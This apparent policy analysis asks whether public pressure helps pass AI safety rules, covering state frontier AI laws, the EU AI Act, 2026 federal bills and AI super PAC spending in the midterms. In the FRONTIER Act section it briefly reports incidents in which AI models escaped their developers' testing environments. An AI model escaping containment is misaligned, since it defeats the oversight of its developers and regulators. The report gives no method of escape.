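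Researchers can't assign protests at random, but the weather affects turnout almost at random. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, used rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept some people at home, so the researchers compared places where it rained that day with places that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry, assuming the two were otherwise similar.

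Places where it did not rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies had bigger rallies and a stronger movement afterwards. Those places also gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterm elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one additional vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend. Madestam and colleagues think that people who came to the first rally later organised more rallies and changed their neighbours' minds.

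The method depends on rain affecting politics only by keeping people away from the rallies. Jonathan Mellon, a political scientist, has collected 194 variables that other researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could be another way for rain to affect politics. Most of these seem unlikely to matter much for one day's rain more than a year before an election. A bigger problem is that neighbouring counties tend to get rain on the same days, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer independent tests than there are counties.

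The Tea Party also had advantages that a new AI campaign would lack. Conservative television promoted the rallies, national groups helped organise them, and a major party was ready to adopt their demands. A protest of a hundred people outside an AI company might have much less effect per person, or no measurable effect.

### The climate bill that died in the Senate

In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219–212 for a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The Senate never voted on it, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010. The bill is a useful comparison for AI regulation because it would have imposed large costs on powerful companies to prevent a harm that many voters thought was serious but distant.

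The sociologist Theda Skocpol blamed the campaign's strategy in *Naming the Problem* (2013). Large environmental groups had spent years negotiating with major companies through a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership. They expected a deal to attract moderate Republicans, and used advertising to show that the public was on their side. But they built few local organisations that could put pressure on members of Congress. Meanwhile Republican voters and activists turned strongly against climate policy, and Republican senators who had been open to cap and trade backed away.

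Skocpol contrasted this with the health care law that Congress passed in March 2010. Its supporters had also bargained with industry, but they had a national network of unions and community groups, Health Care for America Now, which kept up the pressure when the bill was in trouble. Skocpol concluded that a future climate bill would need a broad popular movement and should offer people a tangible benefit, such as a regular payment funded by charges on polluters.

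The comparison is suggestive, but Senate Democrats were more united on health care than on cap and trade. Every Democrat in the Senate voted for the health care bill in December 2009, which gave it exactly the 60 votes it needed. Several Democrats from states that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry were reluctant to support cap and trade, and local climate activists might not have changed their minds. The climate writer Joseph Romm argued that Skocpol also put too little blame on President Obama, who did not push senators hard for the climate bill.

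Corporate lobbying also mattered. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with its lobbying spending. They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, because companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. This fits Olson's account of concentrated costs and suggests that the bill might have had a reasonable chance even without a movement.

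Skocpol's argument is strongest in showing that favorable polls and insider bargaining were not enough to pass the bill. Most of the public supported it in polls, and several large companies, the House and the president backed it, but it still failed. It is much less certain that a movement would have saved it.

### A banking rule that few voters noticed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, is a poor test of whether strong rules need public support. It is a popular example of experts and diplomats making a strong rule, but American consumers had started to avoid aerosol sprays in the mid-1970s, and the press widely reported the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985.

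The first Basel Accord, which central bankers and bank supervisors from 12 countries agreed to in 1988, is a better test. It required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Capital is the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. A bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in ordinary business loans, and $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which had half the weight.

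The accord was not a treaty, but national regulators wrote it into their own binding rules. Their examiners could inspect a bank's books, and the regulators had legal powers to restrict a bank that fell short. Hardly any voters had heard of the accord, yet it had most of what advocates want from AI regulation.

The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 showed that many large banks held too little capital, the political scientist David Singer explains in *Regulating Capital* (2007). American regulators wanted banks to hold more, but the banks complained that they would lose business to foreign rivals with looser rules, especially Japanese banks. Regulators wanted an international minimum because it would raise capital without putting their own banks at a disadvantage. American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard in January 1987, which put pressure on other countries to join.

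Some of the regulated companies therefore had a reason to want the rule, as long as it also bound their competitors. The same could happen in AI if a developer that already pays for careful testing wants its rivals to pay for it too. Quiet rule-making also had drawbacks of the kind Culpepper describes. When the regulators revised the accord in 2004, they let large banks estimate risk with their own models, which gave those banks considerable influence over how much capital they had to hold.

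Politics played some part in the first accord too. In 1983, many members of Congress were unhappy about giving the International Monetary Fund more money because it looked like a bailout for banks that had lent recklessly. Along with the funding, Congress passed a law that required regulators to set minimum capital levels and encourage other countries to do the same. The experts wrote the details quietly, but their mandate came partly from a public argument about bailouts.

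The Basel Accord is good evidence that a strong rule can pass without broad public support for the rule itself. It is weaker evidence that AI rules could pass the same way in the United States, because bank regulators already had examiners and broad legal powers over banks. Congress would have to give a federal agency similar powers over AI developers, and developers would have strong reason to fight that law in a way that banks no longer could by the 1980s.

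## Which AI rules have passed or failed, and what part did the public play?

Public pressure has so far done more to stop AI laws than to pass them. It helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois resulted more from bargaining between legislators, governors and companies, and are weaker than most advocates wanted. The European Union passed a stronger law while most of its citizens took little notice.

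### California's strong bill and its weaker successor

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have been the strictest frontier AI law in the United States. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut their models down. If a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest models covered. Enforcement was the bill's weakest part, because legislators had dropped a planned agency for frontier models after companies objected.

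The bill mattered beyond California. According to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*, the state is home to major AI developers and produces 14.5% of US GDP, so its rules could set a national standard.

Whether Californians supported SB 1047 depended on how a pollster described it. In three polls that summer, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found support of between 59% and 70%. When the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new state agency, fine small start-ups and perhaps drive companies out of the state, only 28% supported it and 46% opposed it. The claim about start-ups was misleading, because hardly any small start-up spends $100 million on training a model. But a real campaign against the bill would have made similar claims, and support might not have stayed as high as 70%.

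The people who spoke up for the bill were mostly prominent individuals and organised groups, including an actors' union, more than a hundred Hollywood figures and about as many current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investment firms opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Critics also thought the computing threshold would go out of date, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025). It might have covered routine models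 while missing smaller ones made dangerous by more efficient training. These objections are reasonable, but a governor who had given way to the industry could have made them too, so the message doesn't show whether the objections or industry pressure mattered more.

California's legislators could have overridden the veto, but they had not overridden one in more than four decades. SB 1047 therefore shows that a popular bill can pass both chambers and still fail because the governor rejects it. It is a poor test of public mobilisation, since few ordinary voters took part.

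After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. SB 53 doesn't require them to take reasonable care against catastrophe or to undergo outside audits.

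The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the signing of SB 53 as the end of "a years-long lobbying battle". The main change since the veto of SB 1047 was in the bill's text. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval, but it endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In June 2026, CSIS found the same pattern across the country. The strictest state bills had failed, and the ones that became law mirrored what companies already did.

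*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, supports a more favourable reading of this pattern. It considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On that view, legislators learned from SB 1047 and wrote a better law. Either way, SB 53 is not evidence that strong AI rules can pass without public pressure, because it fails two of the four tests of a strong rule (independent checks and real penalties).

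### What New York weakened and Illinois restored

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but it also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and companies used the time to lobby for changes. Supporters cited polls in which more than 80% of New Yorkers favoured it. Hochul had already proposed replacing almost all of its text with California's when more than 150 parents wrote to her that December, asking her to sign it unchanged.

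Hochul signed the June version after legislative leaders promised to amend it in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. The amended law still requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's, and it creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

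| Bill | Main duty | Independent check | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yearly outside audit | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Attorney general |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan | None | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Follow a safety plan; release no unreasonably risky model | None | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
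| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety plan | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, with a new state office |

Hochul weakened the bill despite the poll numbers and a letter from parents. They may have prevented a veto, but she could satisfy most people who wanted "an AI safety law" by signing a weaker one. The companies had lawyers to compare the two texts, which few voters would ever do.

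Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, is nearly identical to the other two but restores one of their missing parts, the outside audit that advocates had failed to get in either state, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI had endorsed the framework the three laws share and called the approach "reverse federalism" because states would create a national standard by copying one another. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also says the laws could amount to a national standard in practice, unless the federal government overrides them.

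Dunne suggests this might work because many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so one state could tighten the rules for everyone. Advocates would then need to win in only one legislature, and public support in the other 49 states would matter much less.

### Europe's law, chip controls and China

The European Union's AI Act is the best evidence that a fairly strong AI law can pass without a mass campaign. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and the Commission can fine companies or order a model off the market. The Act's weak point is independent checking, because the developers of these models do most of their own testing. Dunne notes that for AI products more widely, the EU relies on manufacturers to declare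 their own compliance.

The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly covered uses of AI such as hiring and policing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the models that run such products. That November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. After three days of talks in December, negotiators kept binding rules, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

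Voters had little to do with this. An official EU petition against mass surveillance with facial recognition fell far short of the million signatures that would have obliged the Commission to respond, and it wasn't about frontier models. Most of the Germans in Cremaschi and colleagues' survey had never heard of the proposed rules.

One explanation is that most of the companies that would have to pay to comply were American, so European legislators could regulate them without upsetting many local employers or donors. The resistance came from countries that had or wanted their own AI developers, including France, where Mistral is based, and Germany, where Aleph Alpha is based. In the United States the leading developers are local, so the same rules would face much stronger opposition. The European public also played some part, because ChatGPT had made AI front-page news and politicians wanted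 to be seen responding.

The US government has also taken strong action on AI without pressure from voters. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and deliberate violators risked up to 20 years in prison. It did so even though Nvidia had warned that August that an earlier version of the restrictions put about $400 million of its sales at risk in a single quarter. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and hardly any voters had an opinion about chip exports.

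The department could act quickly because Congress had given it broad powers over exports in 2018. In that respect the chip controls resemble the first Basel Accord. But the controls applied to companies that sell chips, and officials justified them by citing the military threat from China. It would be harder to justify a rule that slowed American developers that way, because it might help China.

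Presidents have been more cautious with the developers themselves. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and share safety test results. It was binding, but it did not let officials stop a release. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up federal reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call reports are voluntary. Most Americans in the Verasight poll wanted a power to block risky systems, so executive action doesn't automatically produce the rules people want either.

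China had binding rules for AI services before the EU Act, and voters could not have forced the government to adopt them. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules are strict about political content but barely address catastrophic risk. Chinese companies and academics had some influence, since regulators softened the first draft after receiving comments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found signs of public pressure in earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. In 2020 a magazine exposed how delivery companies' software pushed riders to drive dangerously. Readers were furious, and regulators later added protections for such workers. China shows that a government can make strict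 AI rules without elections, but its example offers little guidance to an American advocate who has to get a bill through Congress.

### How the Senate came to vote 99–1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215–214 to pass a huge budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had.

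The ban became much better known in June, when the Senate took up the bill. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states would lose access to some federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version. Now 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked for the ban's removal. Child-safety groups warned that it would block laws protecting children from chatbots and sexual deepfakes. In a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, about three times as many voters opposed the ban as supported it.

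Senator Marsha Blackburn had reason to object because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' rights, but only if those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Child-safety groups thought this condition would make the exemptions worthless. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and regular guest on Bannon's programme, campaigned against the deal and urged the audience to call their senators. On 30 June Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether. Early on 1 July the Senate agreed, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the ban.

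The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. There were 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, the outcome depended on whether four Republicans joined them. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the ban was likely to fail, and other Republicans had no reason to defend it on the record. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

Public pressure probably helped to win those votes, though how much is unclear. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and they might have objected just as strongly if voters had shown no interest. But Blackburn's timing suggests that the backlash mattered, because the reaction to the deal was the only relevant thing that changed between the Sunday and the Monday. It also helped that some of the opponents were the senators' own allies, who were hard to dismiss as enemies of business or of President Trump.

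Culpepper's account of quiet politics fits this episode well, because the ban made the most progress while few people knew about it and was defeated once it was publicly debated. Its supporters failed again later in 2025, when they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws.

### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

Opponents can stop a bill at any stage, so they can be the weaker side at every stage and still be likely to win. Suppose a federal bill has to pass six stages: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, an agreement between the chambers, and the president's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each, and the chances are independent, it has a 26% chance of becoming law (0.8⁶). Real stages aren't independent, because a bill that does well in one chamber usually has better prospects in the other, but opponents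 still have the advantage of needing to win only once.

Opponents also don't have to agree on anything else. Bannon, Democratic senators and child-safety groups could all vote or campaign to delete one provision, though they would have struggled to write an AI law together. Blackburn did not oppose preemption in general. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that she released a draft in March 2026 that would override at least some state AI laws in favour of a national standard.

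Blocking can help advocates of strong rules, since without the 99–1 vote the laws in California, New York and Illinois might not exist. But a federal bill that puts serious duties on developers will probably include some preemption, because companies want it in exchange. People who oppose any preemption may then help defeat the duties too.

### The federal bills of 2026

This nearly happened with the first major federal proposal of 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft that would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay up to $1 million a day for violating the draft's safety requirements. Safety groups disliked the trade. Roll Call reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy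 group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state that week urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, and that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption of state laws a "non-starter".

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower and tougher bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its main duties depend on a developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and be audited every year. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. That goes further than the procedural audits in Illinois.

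The penalties are larger too, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with California's cap of $1 million. The bill would create a new official in the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules and receive incident reports, and the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would last 45 days at first, or 90 days after a full written finding, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. On paper, the FRONTIER Act passes all four tests, although Congress would still have to pay for the staff.

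It would also override the three state laws, but it would preempt less than the June draft, covering only new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This change won over some critics. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

Incidents probably helped the FRONTIER Act more than polls did. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cites an advanced AI system that had escaped from its developer's testing environment that same week. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) reports that two other members introduced a bill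 the same day to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. But the escape came too late to explain much of the FRONTIER Act's text, which the sponsors had spent seven weeks revising with researchers, companies and advocacy groups. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, similarly says that this "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend". The incident mainly brought the bill attention.

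The Senate moved more slowly. In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. A duty of care would bring back the central idea of SB 1047. Its strength would depend on who decides what is reasonable, and Stan reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

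On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

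The organised pressure on the Senate came mainly from advocacy groups. In a letter of 16 September, ARI (2026) and others asked senators to let the government set binding standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. The signatories ranged from the progressive Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. This kind of coalition can show senators from both parties that a bill is safe to support, but senators can't learn from a letter how many voters would punish them for doing nothing.

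A few experts and advocates got one company to change its position. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model. Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the bill. Anthropic sells itself as the safety-minded AI company, so it has more to lose from this kind of criticism than its competitors do.

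In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline for another House bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states pass stronger rules. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Allowing stronger state rules removes the main objection of many safety groups, but also the industry's main reason to accept a federal law, so the bill may need more public pressure than the FRONTIER Act to pass.

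None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, although 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI in a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bills that do not pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Three House members were setting up a bipartisan caucus on AI safety to prepare for the new Congress. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that these efforts will produce strong rules, because AI companies help write the laws that govern them and fund the campaigns of the legislators who vote on those laws.

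## Do elections reward candidates who want to regulate AI?

Several candidates who wanted stricter AI rules won American elections in 2026, some against opponents the AI industry had spent money to support. There is much less evidence that they won because of their position on AI.

A legislator who expects to gain votes by supporting an AI bill has a reason to support it even if AI companies oppose it. Industry donors spend money on elections to change that expectation.

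### How campaign money discourages legislators

Most of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. They mainly pay for advertisements. As Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the AI super PACs copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and supported allies in both parties.

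A political committee can influence many more legislators than it can afford to attack. Suppose 100 legislators are considering supporting an AI bill, and a committee has enough money to run a serious campaign against four of them. If nobody knows which four it will choose, all 100 have a reason to be careful. But they will worry less if the committee's targets keep winning their elections.

The high success rates that committees advertise can be misleading. Fairshake said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

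### Two AI networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Estimates of its total funds range from about $100 million at launch to $140 million in *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026). It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

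Public First wants stronger safeguards. It was founded by two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, and has a committee for each party. Most of its known money comes from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million donation in February 2026, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. Sledge reports that Anthropic has barred a non-profit associated with Public First from spending Anthropic's millions on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. The fight is therefore partly among AI companies and their investors, not just between the industry and its critics.

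AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, mostly in primaries, where each party's voters choose their candidate. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Sledge found that 42% of that was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York.

Few advertisements asked voters to choose between AI policies. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration agency ICE. Crypto committees used similar tactics in 2024, running advertisements that avoided mentioning crypto (Fortune, 2024). When the networks did discuss AI, they mostly talked about innovation, regulation and competition with other countries, according to Tran (2026) in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*. They said little about electricity bills and the other local costs that made people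 angry about data centres. If an advertisement about immigration defeats a supporter of AI rules, the loss may still frighten other legislators, but it is not evidence that voters dislike the rules.

### A Utah legislator who defied the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill that would have required more transparency from AI companies, and the White House pressed him to drop it. He then challenged Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in the June 2026 Republican primary, attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. Leading the Future supported McCay, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.

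Fiefia won with 7,038 votes (69.5%) to McCay's 3,088 (30.5%), according to the state's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Advocates of AI rules like this result because a Republican who defied both the industry and a Republican president won easily.

But local people offered other explanations. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, cited McCay's part in changing the state flag, which had annoyed some conservatives, and Fiefia's popularity in an overlapping House district (KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026)). McCay blamed high prices and a bill he had sponsored to spend about $1 billion on bringing professional hockey to Salt Lake City, outside his district. In KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*, the political consultant Taylor Morgan called Fiefia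 a strong challenger who had spent his campaign money well and worked unusually hard.

Fiefia told The Salt Lake Tribune that voters most often raised affordability, growth and protecting children online (*Utah voters have felt ignored for years*, 2026). Protecting children online overlaps with Fiefia's work on AI, so the AI issue may well have helped, but it is unlikely to account for most of a 39-point margin. The race is also a weak test of whether Leading the Future's spending works, because it is unclear how much the group spent on McCay.

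Data centres seem to have mattered more in another Utah primary that day. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, chaired an authority that had approved a huge data centre called Stratos. Stephanie Hollist beat him by 43.1% to 34.1% in a three-way race, although he spent $719,143 to her $297,000 (Schott, *More than $1 million spent in primary that ousted Stuart Adams*, 2026). Cann thought the race would almost certainly not have been competitive without the project. Yet Representative Blake Moore, who did not oppose Stratos, won his primary with 56.7% against a challenger who made the project a central issue. Voters may have punished Adams for approving Stratos, but not every politician who was willing to accept it.

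Both AI networks also supported winners in Utah. Deseret News (2026) reported that Think Big spent $450,000 on the Democrat Ben McAdams, while Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $880,000 on Representative Celeste Maloy. Maloy won with 65.7% and later helped write the outline of the SAFE AI Act.

### The most expensive House primary of the year

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic district in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race in total, which Sataua describes as the most of any House primary that year.

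Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a data centre moratorium (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026), so voters could not have rejected AI regulation by choosing him. He also had an advantage unrelated to AI, because he had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had his support.

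Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, thinks Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is an ally of Bores, and candidates often rise from single digits as voters learn who is running. Public First's $15 million probably helped Bores too.

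Leading the Future may have helped keep Bores out of Congress, but the candidate who beat him also supports the RAISE Act. That looks like a poor return on $8.1 million. The spending could still discourage other legislators from backing AI regulation, since few politicians want to lose, even to someone who agrees with them.

### The races of November 2026

The AI networks were much less active in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent.

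The table shows five of the closer races in which AI groups spent money. The vote shares come from counts published the day after the election.

| Race | Result | Money from groups favouring light rules | Money from groups favouring stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Andrews (D) 51.1%, Graham (R) 46.7% | $4.8 million for Graham | – |
| Montana, 1st District | Forstag (D) 51.5%, Flint (R) 45.7% | $590,000 for Flint | – |
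| North Carolina, 1st District | Davis (D) 50.1%, Buckhout (R) 46.8% | $509,000 for Buckhout, in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout |
| Florida, 25th District | Moskowitz (D) 51.5%, Singer (R) 46.4% | $260,000 for Moskowitz | $857,000 for Singer |
| Nebraska, Senate | Ricketts (R) 50.3%, Osborn (independent) 43.7% | – | $274,000 for Ricketts |

South Carolina is the best case for an effect of AI on votes. Darline Graham joined the Senate in July, after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website with that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a television advertisement in which a group supporting Democrats used the industry's money against Graham, claiming that data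 centres were paying for her campaign so that they would face no regulations.

Andrews won by 4.4 percentage points, so the issue could have decided the race if it made 2.2% of voters switch from Graham to Andrews, which is quite plausible. But Andrews also campaigned on the cost of living, health care and the war with Iran, and Democrats did very well in other Republican states. They also won the Senate race in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). President Trump had won Kansas by about 16 points in 2024 and South Carolina by about 18, so most of the swing in South Carolina probably had the same causes as the one in Kansas.

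The Florida race shows why it is risky to credit either network with a victory. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Public First gave the Republican more than three times as much support, and the Democrat won. Public First also spent $960,000 on a Republican primary candidate in Alabama's 2nd District, who lost to the Democrat in November. In Colorado's 8th District, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Democrats ran in six of these seven races and won all six, whichever AI network's spending favored them.

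### How much AI affected the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith and two colleagues at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, say AI was "rarely the headline issue" in the campaign. But Chow (2026) argues in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger at data centres helped Democrats win. Both could be right, because an issue can sway a few close races without dominating a national campaign.

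The polls before the election fit that view. Voters ranked AI far below the economy and trusted the two parties about equally on it, so general worry about AI gave them little reason to prefer Democrats. Data centres gave voters a clearer choice between the parties. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 for sceptics to 5 for enthusiasts, and Rouhandeh reports that the average score on data centres was 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. These votes show strong opposition to data centres, but many of the people who cast them may have chosen their candidates for other reasons.

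Asking voters in an exit poll whether AI affected their vote could not settle the question. Someone who dislikes data centres and voted for a Democrat might say yes, even if they have always voted for Democrats. The $2.5 trillion fall in the value of technology shares in the days after the election cannot settle it either, because it reflects what investors expect from the new Congress, not why people voted for it.

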